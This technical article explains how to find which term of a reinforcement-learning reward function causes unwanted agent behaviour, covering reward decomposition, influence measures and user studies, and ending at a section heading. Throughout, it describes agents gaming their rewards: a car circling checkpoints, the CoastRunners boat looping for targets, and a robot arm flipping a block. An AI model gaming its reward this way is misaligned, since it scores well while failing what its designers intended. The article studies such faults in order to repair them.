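# Localizing which part of a reward function causes unwanted agent behaviour

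## What a reward function is made of, and what it means to blame one part

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and observes the next state. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one race or one attempt at a puzzle, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. The learning algorithm has no other information about what counts as success, so the designer has to express the whole task in the reward.

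Most designers write the reward as a short program that adds up several terms. When the agent learns unwanted behaviour, they have to find the part of the program that caused it. Software engineers call this search fault localization when they do it in ordinary code. It is harder with rewards because the code affects behaviour only through training. A faulty reward rarely crashes or prints an error, so the first sign of a fault is usually odd behaviour hours or days later.

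In symbols, the reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = \sum_i w_i \, c_i(t) \, x_i(t)$$

where $x_i(t)$ is the quantity that term $i$ measures, such as forward speed, $c_i(t)$ is 1 when the term's condition holds and 0 when it does not, and $w_i$ is the term's weight. Adding up over an episode gives a return of $\sum_i w_i N_i$, where $N_i$ is the total that term $i$ measured while its condition held. The return therefore divides exactly into one share per term.

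The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a simulated two-legged robot that researchers use to test learning algorithms, has a reward with four terms. The robot earns 5 at every step while its torso is between 1 and 2 metres above the ground, plus 1.25 times its forward speed. It loses 0.1 times the squared size of its action and a tiny multiple of the squared contact forces on its body. The height test is a condition, and the 5, the 1.25 and the 0.1 are weights. Walking at one metre per second adds only 1.25 per step to the 5 for staying upright, so a robot that falls because it hurries loses far more reward than the extra speed earns.

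### A car that circles

Suppose a designer wants a simulated racing car to finish a course. An episode lasts at most 100 steps and ends early if the car reaches the goal or crashes. Term G adds 10 when the car reaches the goal, K adds 1 for each checkpoint it passes, F adds 0.2 for each forward step, and T subtracts 0.05 for every step. The return is the sum of these rewards, with no discount for later ones.

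| Behaviour | Steps | G | K | F | T | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the course | 20 | 10 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 17 |
| Circles past the checkpoints | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 | −5 | 35 |
| Stands still | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Crashes after two forward steps | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The agent circles because circling earns about twice as much as finishing. Finishing earns less because reaching the goal ends the episode. A car about to cross the line can collect a reward of 10 and stop, or drive on for another 80 steps at 0.35 per step, for a total of 28.

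This is reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the reward through behaviour that fails the intended objective. The intended objective is what the designer wants done, and the reward only approximates it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the same thing *Specification gaming*, the title of their paper, and attribute it to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which is working correctly when it finds the circling policy.

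K and F are in the reward to make learning easier. An untrained agent that drives at random will rarely reach the goal, so small rewards along the way give it something to learn from. Such terms are called shaping terms and are very common. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 used shaping. They studied eight of the 13 closely, and none stated which terms were shaping and which were the true reward.

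Shaping can be safe if it is based on a potential. The designer gives each state $s$ a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, and rewards the agent with the change in potential, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, at each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final potential minus the first one. If the potential at the end of every episode is zero, that total depends only on the starting state, so shaping cannot change which policy is best. Under this scheme, a car would lose on one half of the loop whatever it gained on the other, whereas K and F never subtract reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that shaping that is not based on a potential can change the optimal policy.

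### Blame as a counterfactual

The table shows the reward the agent collects by circling. Blaming part of the reward function for a behaviour means claiming that the agent would not have learned that behaviour if the designer had changed that part and trained again.

The two can give different answers. T takes 5 points away from the circling car, so the table gives no reason to suspect it. But if T subtracted 0.3 per step instead of 0.05, finishing would earn 12 and circling 10. Raising G from 10 to 29 would also make finishing the better option, with 36 points against 35. If any change to a term counts, the definition therefore blames both the goal bonus and the time penalty, though most designers would not blame them for a car that collects the same checkpoints forever. The definition needs to specify the change being considered, such as deleting a term, doubling a weight or tightening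 a condition, and its result holds only for that change.

The alternative repairs are also not equally good. With G at 29 and episodes extended to 200 steps, circling earns 70 against the same 36. The larger bonus made circling the worse option at one episode length but did not remove the loop. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models by reinforcement learning, makes this point about sums in general. Each term adds to the total independently of the others, so an agent may always be able to collect reward from some mix of terms without producing the result the designer wanted, and retuning the weights only changes which mix it finds. In one run, the reward stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, and the remedy was to change the form of the reward. On that view, the part to blame can be the adding of terms itself.

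Several terms can also be jointly to blame. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) lists redundancy, in which terms overlap in what they reward, as one of three recurring failures in reward design. K and F overlap because a car driving round the track collects both. When either of two terms is enough to sustain a behaviour, changing only one may have no effect, and a test that changes one term at a time would identify neither as a cause.

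A single retraining is also weak evidence, because the same reward can give different policies under different seeds, the random starting points of training runs. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, built a tool with a suitable procedure for separating the effect of a change from chance. They train ten agents on an original program and ten on a version with one deliberate change, using the same ten seeds. They run each pair on test episodes, count successes and failures, and apply Fisher's exact test. The change counts as having an effect if at least half of the pairs differ at the 5% level. They built the tool to check whether a set of tests can detect faults, so they discard any pair in which the changed agent does better than the original. Someone looking for the faulty part of a reward would keep exactly those pairs, because there the original is the faulty version and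 the change is the candidate repair.

Knox and colleagues offer a check that needs no retraining. They take an episode with the unwanted behaviour, change it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compute the return of each version. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. This shows that the reward favours the behaviour, which is worth knowing before starting ten training runs, but it doesn't identify which part of the reward is responsible.

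### Faults inside the reward

Thomas and colleagues also catalogued faults found in practice. They hand-labelled 2,787 posts and code changes from GitHub and question-and-answer sites, and identified 48 types of fault in eight categories. The reward category includes weights that are hard to set by hand, rewards that arrive too rarely to learn from, rewards that don't cover some of the agent's possible behaviour, wrong scaling, and shaping whose potential is not zero at the final step. Because the catalogue includes only faults that developers noticed and wrote about, it may miss rewards that teach the wrong behaviour without obvious signs. It is therefore a better guide to the variety of faults than to their frequency.

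*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid), training agents on them and grading the agents by a separate true reward. Four of the flawed rewards had the right components but the wrong weights, four measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing over too small an area. As the policy networks grew, the true reward dropped in five of the nine cases. Those five included three of the rewards that measured the wrong thing, the one that covered too small an area, and only one of the misweighted rewards, which penalized lane changes too lightly. This pattern is a reason not to blame the weights first, although nine hand-built cases cannot settle the matter, and in Riverraid a reward that penalized jerky movement too lightly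 did harm once training went on long enough.

Wrong weights can still do a lot of damage. Knox and colleagues took nine published rewards for self-driving cars and compared two trips: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher return. The racing reward above has the same defect, with 0.3 for crashing and −5 for standing still. They then calculated how many kilometres per collision a car would have to achieve under each reward for driving to score better than staying parked. Even under the strictest reward, driving scored better for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where the comparison is unfair.) Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy crash penalty can teach an agent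 early in training never to move, and suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

The racing example, where the fault is a term the agent can collect repeatedly, has a real precedent. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Even in this standard example, the fault could equally be described as a missing term for finishing the race.

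Even a small reward term can cause unwanted behaviour. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model wrote a reward function for a grid puzzle in which the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. The function gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles, accumulating reward, and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) identifies two conditions an environment must meet for small rewards of this kind to be dangerous: the agent cannot visit the truly rewarding states often, and it can often visit other states that lead towards them but are worth little in themselves. Under these conditions, even a slight reward for the intermediate states can cause severe misalignment. An environment meets both conditions if reaching the goal ends the episode but reaching a checkpoint does not.

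Conditions go wrong when the test in the code accepts cases the designer would have excluded. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block, and the arm turned the block upside down so that its bottom face was on top. Researchers had used the Humanoid environment for years before version 5 fixed a simpler error, which gave the robot its 5 points for being upright at every step, even when it had fallen. By default the episode ends as soon as the robot falls, so it received the points wrongly only once. With that setting off, a robot lying on the floor would have kept receiving them. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, giving the reward only when its condition holds led to faster learning.

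A term can also apply under the right condition but measure the wrong quantity. In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, the objective was a short average commute, but the reward was for high average speed. Small policy networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Large ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge, which kept average speed high because most of the cars were already on the highway and could keep their speed. The reward was the same in both cases, so if someone tests one part of a reward by changing it and retraining with a smaller network to save money, the unwanted behaviour may disappear because of the network's size rather than the change.

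### The term that is not there

Some reward functions are faulty because they leave something out. Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to set pandemic restrictions, using a reward that counted public health and the economy but not the political cost of restrictions. The larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see much sign of infection, and did well on both health and the economy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the same simulation to test a method of correcting rewards with human preferences. In that paper, the policy trained on the incomplete reward keeps restrictions high even when infections are low.

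Deleting or reweighting the existing terms of a reward function cannot reveal a missing one. Suppose two episodes have identical totals $N_i$ for every term in the reward and differ only in political cost, which the reward omits. Their returns are equal under any weights, and also after any deletion, since deleting a term is the same as setting its weight to zero. Delta debugging has the same limit, because it only removes parts of a failing input until removing any single remaining part would make the failure disappear.

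Worse, such a search may identify the wrong term. Deleting the public-health term would probably end the early lockdowns, since nothing else in the reward favours them. By the counterfactual definition, the health term is then responsible, but a designer who removed it would have a policy that ignores the disease. Reading the code doesn't help either, because it contains only the terms somebody remembered to include.

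Identifying a missing piece requires information from outside the reward, either from people who watch the agent and object to what it does or from an independently written list of outcomes. For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest eight: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone else. Checking a reward against such a list takes an afternoon, but it can only reveal omissions that the list covers.

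### The same symptom from outside the reward

Seven of the eight categories in Thomas and colleagues' catalogue lie outside the reward function, and several can produce behaviour that looks like reward hacking. Exploration is a simple example. If the racing car's early random driving never reaches the goal, the agent has no experience of G and will circle no matter how much reward G gives.

The discount factor $\gamma$ has a subtler effect. Many algorithms multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. In the racing example, with a checkpoint every five steps on both routes, finishing is worth 8.0 and circling 6.6 at $\gamma = 0.95$, so the best policy finishes. At $\gamma = 0.99$, finishing is worth 14.6 and circling 21.9, so raising that one setting would make the car start circling even though nobody had changed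 the reward. Thomas and colleagues count the discount factor as part of the reward function, although it is usually listed among the training settings. It is also easy to lose track of. Of ten self-driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail, only one fully reported its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step length.

Simulators also have bugs, which agents can exploit. Pan and colleagues rewarded a Riverraid plane for surviving without shooting, and some agents triggered a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. The reward was harmless in that game as long as the plane actually flew. A simulator bug can also disable a reward term. Users reported in the GitHub issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that contact forces on two simulated robots, including Humanoid, were always zero under version 2.0 of the physics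 engine MuJoCo. The penalty for hard impacts was therefore always zero too, even though its code was correct.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases caused by flawed rewards and cases caused by environments with too few constraints, because fixing them requires changing the reward or the environment respectively. It describes the boundary as fuzzy, since reward and environment together define the task. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) deliberately introduces bugs in both the reward and the environment. In its data-centre cooling task, one version of the agent exploits a reward based only on energy use at each instant, and another has a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high.

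A simulator whose physics is known can now be checked separately from the reward function. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) starts from equations that a correct simulator must satisfy. For instance, the squared sine and cosine of a joint angle must add up to 1, and a frictionless pendulum that nothing is pushing must keep its energy. The method records the simulator's motion and measures how badly each equation fails compared with a trusted reference. The equation that fails shows where the fault lies. A second stage varies one physical constant at a time, such as the mass of a limb, to find the one whose change explains the discrepancy.

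They planted 15 faults in simulations of a two-link pendulum and a two-joint arm, including wrong masses and scrambled observations. With noise-free data, the method located all 15 and identified the wrong constant in all seven cases caused by a single constant. With slight noise, it located 12 but identified only two of the seven constants. A simpler test, which ran the faulty and correct simulators side by side and compared their states, detected all 15 faults but could not identify which equation had failed in any of them. When they gave a standard statistical test the separate errors for each equation, it located 14. The gain came more from listing the parts separately than from the algebra. Similarly, a low score on a benchmark that measures the trained policy separately from its reward can show that something is wrong, and a breakdown of the reward by term helps the designer find where.

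The method needs a trusted reference, and it does not cover robots whose movement depends on repeated contact with the ground, which rules out most walking robots. Where it applies, it is worth running before investigating the reward, because a healthy learning curve is poor evidence that the simulator's physics is right. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael trained pendulum agents with a shaping term derived from a simulator whose mass was wrong by 100%. These agents learned as fast as those with the correct term. On a measure of performance over the whole of training, they scored −90.8, compared with −91.3 for agents with the correct term and −147.8 for agents without shaping.

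## Splitting the agent's predictions by reward term

Many trained agents choose each action by predicting how much reward will follow. The prediction, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on. Because this is a single number, the designer cannot tell from it which reward term made one action look better than another. Value decomposition replaces it with a separate prediction for each term.

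### One prediction per term

Write $R_i$ for what term $i$ pays before weighting, so that the reward at each step is $\sum_i w_i R_i$. Then, for an agent that starts in $s$, takes $a$ and follows $\pi$,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i(t)\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(t)\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a).$$

The middle step is exact, since it only swaps the two sums and replaces the expectation of a sum with the sum of the expectations. A term can depend on the state in any way, provided the reward adds the terms together. The weights stay outside the component predictions $Q_i$, so a designer can change a weight and recompute the value of the current policy without learning new predictions.

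All the components have to describe the same policy. In an early method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), they don't. HRA was designed to speed up learning, and it trains each component as if the agent would act to maximise that term alone from the next step on. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, tested it on a small grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure, where reaching the treasure ends the episode. The HRA agent stopped in the cell below the treasure and walked into the wall until time ran out. Its gold component predicted the reward for fetching the gold, its treasure component predicted the reward for taking the treasure, and the sum counted both.

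Their own rule, drQ, first finds the next action $a^+$ with the highest total value across all terms. It then moves every component towards $r_i + \gamma Q_i(s', a^+)$, where $r_i$ is the reward just received from that term and $s'$ is the next state. They proved that drQ converges to the best policy and the correct components for it when the agent stores its values in a table. They also tested a variant called drSARSA, which learns the value of the policy the agent follows during training, including its random exploratory moves. Its predictions therefore account for accidents that the finished agent will no longer have.

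### Training a critic with several outputs

Robots and other agents with continuous actions often learn by an actor-critic method. One neural network, the actor, represents the policy. Another, the critic, predicts the policy's value, and training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher predicted value. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) describe how to decompose almost any such method. The designer gives the critic one output per reward term, trains each output on its own term's reward with the critic's usual update rule, and uses the weighted sum of the outputs to update the actor.

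They applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for keeping actions random so that the agent keeps exploring. Their version, SAC-D, treats this bonus as another reward term. The simplest version of SAC-D did markedly worse than ordinary SAC, so they made two changes to close the gap.

SAC trains two critics and uses the lower prediction, because training an actor to maximise predicted reward also favours actions whose reward is overestimated. Taking the lower prediction separately for each term is too pessimistic. If one critic predicts 10 and 4 for two terms and the other predicts 8 and 7, the totals are 14 and 15, but the term-by-term minimums add up to 12, which is lower than either total. SAC-D therefore uses all the outputs of the critic with the lower total.

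The other change deals with interference between outputs that share a network. An update that improves the prediction for one term can worsen the prediction for another, so MacGlashan and colleagues added conflict-averse gradient descent, an existing technique that reweights the updates to help the output that is improving least.

On eight simulated control tasks, SAC-D with both changes scored slightly higher overall than SAC, though its results varied more. With only the first change, it scored close to SAC on most tasks but failed on Ant, a four-legged robot. Ant episodes rarely end early, so the critic had few examples of an ending and made huge errors on them. Removing early endings from the task closed most of the gap. Conflict-averse updates make training much slower. On one walking task, SAC ran at 174 training steps per second, SAC-D at 142, and SAC-D with conflict-averse updates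 at 26. Those figures come from a standard numerical solver, which a faster one could replace.

Robotics researchers now split critics by reward term for reasons unrelated to debugging. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses one output per term to detect when two objectives would change the policy in opposite directions, then removes the conflicting part of the lower-priority update. *SLAC* (2025), a method for learning on physical robots, uses the split to update each part of the action only with the terms it can affect. *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026) sorts its rewards into three groups with one output each. A designer using such a system already has per-term predictions. However, the critics in the first and third systems predict the value of a state, not of each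 action in it, so they cannot directly compare an action with one the agent rejected.

### Splitting an agent that is already trained

Expected rewards can be split by component without retraining an agent whose critic has a single output. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models answer an engineer's questions about a trained agent. When the question is about expected rewards, one model rewrites the reward code to return each component separately. The system then runs the policy in a simulator from the state the engineer asked about and adds up the discounted rewards by component and by time. Another model checks the rewritten code, and a third suggests corrections when the code fails.

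Kim and colleagues tried it on a standard control problem in which two pumps have to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at set levels. The split showed that the agent first reduced the error in one tank and only later reduced both. With GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples, the system chose the right kind of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions. That figure doesn't measure whether the models split the reward code correctly. A designer can partly check the split by adding up the components on recorded steps and comparing the sum with the original reward.

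Simulation shows what reward the policy will collect, without the critic's errors, but sometimes the designer is looking for those errors. It also requires a simulator that the designer trusts.

### Why the car drives past the line

A designer can use the predictions for each reward term to examine why the agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$. Juozapaitis and colleagues compute the difference $\Delta_i = w_i Q_i(s,a_1) - w_i Q_i(s,a_2)$ for each term and draw it as a bar. They call the list of differences a reward difference explanation.

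The racing car faces such a choice at the finish line, where it can cross or circle for the remaining 80 steps. Without discounting, the predictions are:

| Term | Drive on | Cross the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (goal) | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| K (checkpoints) | 16 | 0 | +16 |
| F (forward steps) | 16 | 0 | +16 |
| T (time) | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 28 | 10 | +18 |

Some rewards have a dozen terms or more, which makes their bars harder to read than the four here. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the critical reasons for and against. Let $d$ be the total size of the negative differences, here 10 + 4 = 14. The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of terms whose differences add up to more than $d$. Either K or F is enough alone, since 16 exceeds 14. Ties between equally small sets are broken by the larger sum and then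 by alphabetical order, which selects F.

The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why every reason in MSX⁺ is needed. The threshold $v$ is the sum of the differences in MSX⁺, leaving out the smallest, and MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative differences whose total size exceeds $v$. Since F is the only member of MSX⁺ here, $v$ is zero and one negative difference is enough, so the rule selects the largest, G. The full explanation is then that the forward bonus outweighs the goal bonus.

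That is true, but it would mislead someone trying to repair the reward, because it leaves out K. If the designer deletes only F, driving on is still worth 12 against 10 for crossing. Deleting only K gives the same result. The minimal explanation finds terms that are enough to justify the choice, but a designer looking for the fault needs terms whose removal would change it. The full list of differences is safer. Removing a term reverses the agent's current preference only if that term's difference is larger than the total difference. Here the total is 18 and K and F contribute 16 each, so removing one of them is not enough, but removing both takes away 32 and reverses the preference.

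The finish line is an unusually good place to ask the question because the agent cannot undo crossing it. Elsewhere, the agent can take a different action once and then return immediately to its old behaviour, so the differences are small. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) found this with a simulated car on a highway in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. They chose states where the predicted values of the actions differed most and forced one different action there, but the car returned to its original path so quickly that the two trips looked almost identical.

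### Influence, and why a large term can have little of it

Comparing pairs of actions is awkward when an action consists of continuous quantities, such as the torques on a robot's joints. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure how strongly each term affects the choice of action. Their ideal measure is the distance between the best policy's action and that of the policy that would be best without term $i$. This is close to a deletion test, and computing it would require training a new agent for every term.

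They avoid the retraining with two approximations. They keep the predictions for the current policy and leave term $i$ out of the sum, giving $Q_{\neg i} = \sum_{j \neq i} w_j Q_j$. Then, rather than search for the best action under each sum, they take one small step uphill from $\bar a$, the action the policy currently prefers, and compare the two steps:

$$I_i(s) = \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{\bar a} Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_{\bar a} Q_{\neg i}(s,\bar a) \big\rVert.$$

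Here $\lambda$ is the step size and $\nabla_{\bar a}$ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the action raises the prediction fastest and how steeply the prediction rises. Dividing a term's influence by the sum of all the terms' influences gives its share, called fractional influence.

Since $Q$ and $Q_{\neg i}$ differ only by $w_i Q_i$, the formula reduces to $\lambda |w_i| \lVert \nabla_{\bar a} Q_i(s,\bar a) \rVert$. A term's influence therefore depends on how steeply its predicted value changes with the action, however large that value is. A term with a large value that is the same for every action has little influence, because the agent will receive the reward whatever it does and so has no reason to choose one action over another.

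For example, the Humanoid robot receives a bonus of 5 per step for staying upright. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus adds up to about 500 for a robot that never falls, four times the total from walking at one metre per second. While the robot is well balanced, small changes in its movements barely affect that total, so the speed term has more influence on its actions. When the robot starts to topple, the upright bonus begins to depend on the next action and becomes more influential.

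The second approximation can give two terms the same influence even when removing one would change the action far more than removing the other. Suppose an action is a single number $a$ and the predictions for two terms are $-a^2$ and $-10(a-1)^2$. Their sum is highest at about $a = 0.91$. Removing the second term would move the best action to 0, while removing the first would move it only to 1. At 0.91 the two slopes are equal and opposite, so the formula gives both terms the same influence. Real policies are seldom exactly at such a peak, but a near tie between two terms may mean only that their slopes nearly cancel.

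### Faults that the method has found

The clearest success was with Bipedal Walker Hardcore, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to cross obstacles and pits. Its reward has a term for moving forward, penalties for falling and for effort, and a small shaping term for keeping the head steady. At the start of training, the robot moves at random and falls far more often than it walks. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the penalty for falling had much more influence than the forward term during this period. The agent had learned to stand still, and its predictions for forward progress were close to zero.

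They then set the weight of the failure penalty to 0.01 and raised it towards 1 during training, as Knox and colleagues had recommended for crash penalties. In ten runs with this schedule, the robots made significantly more forward progress over the first 200,000 updates than in ten runs with a constant weight. This is better evidence than a chart of influence, because the researchers changed the suspected weight and retrained. The agent eventually learned a good policy even without the schedule, so the penalty had only slowed learning.

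Measuring only at the end of training would have missed this fault, because the forward term dominated by then. In one run of a trained agent, the failure penalty dominated at only two points, when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it met an obstacle it could not pass and stood still rather than fall.

Two groups have used decomposition on Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft gently on a pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the crash penalty to matter most near the pad, but found that the shaping terms for speed and distance determined almost all of the agent's decisions there. MacGlashan and colleagues used a different algorithm and the influence metric, and also found that shaping terms, in their case for position, angle and speed, kept a large influence throughout training.

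Whether that is a fault depends on the shaping. If the shaping is based on a potential that ends at zero, its remaining rewards add up to minus the current potential, whatever the agent does next. With discounting, this holds only if the shaping formula includes the same discount factor. Correct predictions for such a term would be the same for every action, so its influence would be zero. A shaping term with a large influence therefore either can change which policy is best or is badly predicted. Both are worth investigating, although the agents in Lunar Lander did learn to land.

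Component predictions can also show that the reward is not at fault. MacGlashan and colleagues compared each prediction on Lunar Lander with the reward the agent received, and found a mismatch in the landing term just after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before giving the landing reward, and the agent's observations do not change during the wait, so the agent could not tell how much longer it would last. After they added an observation that counts the time since the craft stopped moving, the correlation between predicted and actual landing reward over the last 25 steps rose from 0.52 to nearly 1.

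A prediction with an impossible sign also reveals an error. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that their HRA agent predicted large positive totals for penalties, which can only be negative. They traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's parameters. Its updates produced small positive predictions early in training, which the critic then amplified by learning from its own output. If the agent had predicted only one total for all the reward terms, the other terms could have hidden the error.

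### How well people read the bars

Researchers made these diagnoses by examining their own agents. Several groups have tested whether other people can use the same information, mostly with participants who had no training in AI.

The earliest of these experiments is also the one whose task most resembles finding a bug. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game. The others also saw reward bars, maps of what the agent was attending to, or both. Participants then described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who had seen reward bars scored higher than people who had not (p = 0.012), but only the group that saw both bars and maps did significantly better than the group that saw only the game (p = 0.005).

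The agent in that game wrongly predicted heavy penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, because it had learned by the drSARSA rule and its predictions included random shots from training. Only eight participants noticed this flaw, all of them among the roughly 60 who had seen the reward bars. The bars could also make the agent harder to predict. At three of the 14 decisions, the people with the most information were the worst at predicting the agent's next move, and those with none were the best.

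In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different reward weights and asked people which of two reward terms each agent prioritised. They analysed answers from 127 people for a highway simulation and 159 for Pacman. Some participants saw bars with still images and others saw short videos without bars. The bars improved accuracy in both games, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 on the highway and below 0.001 in Pacman. People still often misjudged the hardest cases, even with bars. For one driving agent that received 8 for speed and 5 for changing lanes, people with bars identified its priorities correctly 44% or 55% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the scenes, compared with 18% or 26% for people without bars.

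Another reason to be cautious about that result is that Septon and colleagues trained their agents by the HRA rule, in which each component ignores the others. The bars may therefore have shown rewards the agent would never collect, as in the grid with the treasure. This matters less for judging which term has the larger weight than for finding out why an agent misbehaves.

Amitai and colleagues paired the reward bars with videos of what would have happened if the car had taken its second-best action. In a study of 115 people, each of whom saw one type of explanation, the average share of correct answers was 31% with an ordinary summary of the agent's driving, 42% with the paired videos, 45% with reward bars and 64% with both bars and paired videos. In a second study, 49 people each tried the last three formats, and the averages were 40% with paired videos, 48% with bars and 63% with both.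 The combined format was the least popular in the second study, where 53% of participants ranked it last.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people which of four reward functions had produced a Ms. Pacman agent, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They did not test a split by reward term. The closest explanation they tested described the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, and it led to 34.9% correct answers. Most of the gain over guessing came from the one agent whose rewards were negative, which people could recognize from the sign alone. Clips of similar moments from the agent's training did better, at 53%. Participants were generally overconfident, and their accuracy was unrelated to how easy they found an explanation, so people are poor judges of whether an explanation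 has helped them.

No participant in these experiments was asked to find and repair a faulty reward, and few of the experiments included the people who would do that job in practice. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (2023) did include such people, with 54 software engineers as participants.

### Scoring explanations by repairs

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, a proposal from August 2026, would measure repair directly. Its benchmark, EvalXRL, gives a language model that can write and run code a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, such as reward decomposition. The model may use the method as often as its budget allows, change the code, retrain the agent and submit the result. The score is

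$$\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where the three quantities are the performance of the repaired agent, the broken one and one that never had the fault. If the broken agent scores 20, the sound one 80 and the repaired one 65, the repair earns 0.75.

A capable model might find the bug by reading the code, so the plan includes a control with no explanation method, and each method gets credit only for its improvement over that control's score. In another control, the model receives a description of the bug, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in repairing the bug rather than diagnosing it. Two of the planned faults are in the reward of a treasure-hunting game. One cuts the prize for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, so that staying near small treasures earns more reward. The other adds a step penalty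 with a similar effect.

The proposal predicts that some method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. The minimal explanation for the racing car could do this, since it names F and omits K. The proposal leaves the pilot run to a follow-up paper, and no results appear to have been published by early December 2026. No one has yet directly measured how much reward decomposition helps people repair a reward.

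### Predictions about a policy that retraining would replace

Component predictions describe the agent's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues state this as a limitation, because the designer cannot learn what to expect after the agent has trained on new weights just by changing the weights in the sum.

The prediction for each reward term depends on the current policy, which is what the designer wants to change, so a useful fix can be overlooked. In the racing example, raising the goal bonus G from 10 to 29 is one of the changes that would make finishing the better option. But a circling car never crosses the line, so its prediction for G is zero at every point on the track and for every action except crossing itself. G therefore has no influence almost everywhere, and a designer might wrongly conclude that it is irrelevant.

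A repair chosen from these predictions can also fail. If the designer removes K and F from the sums at the finish line, driving on is worth −4 and crossing is worth 10, so the car ought to cross. But retraining starts with a car that drives at random and, without K and F to guide it, may never reach the goal. It would then receive only the time penalty. Circling or standing still for 100 steps loses 5 points, while crashing after two steps loses 0.1, so the car would learn to crash as soon as it could.

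Predictions are still useful for deciding which term to change first, because they take little compute. Lunar Lander's reward has nine terms, and one training run gives predictions for all of them. Retraining without each term, using ten seeds per term, would take 90 runs, plus ten with the original reward for comparison.

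## Ranking reward conditions by comparing good and bad episodes

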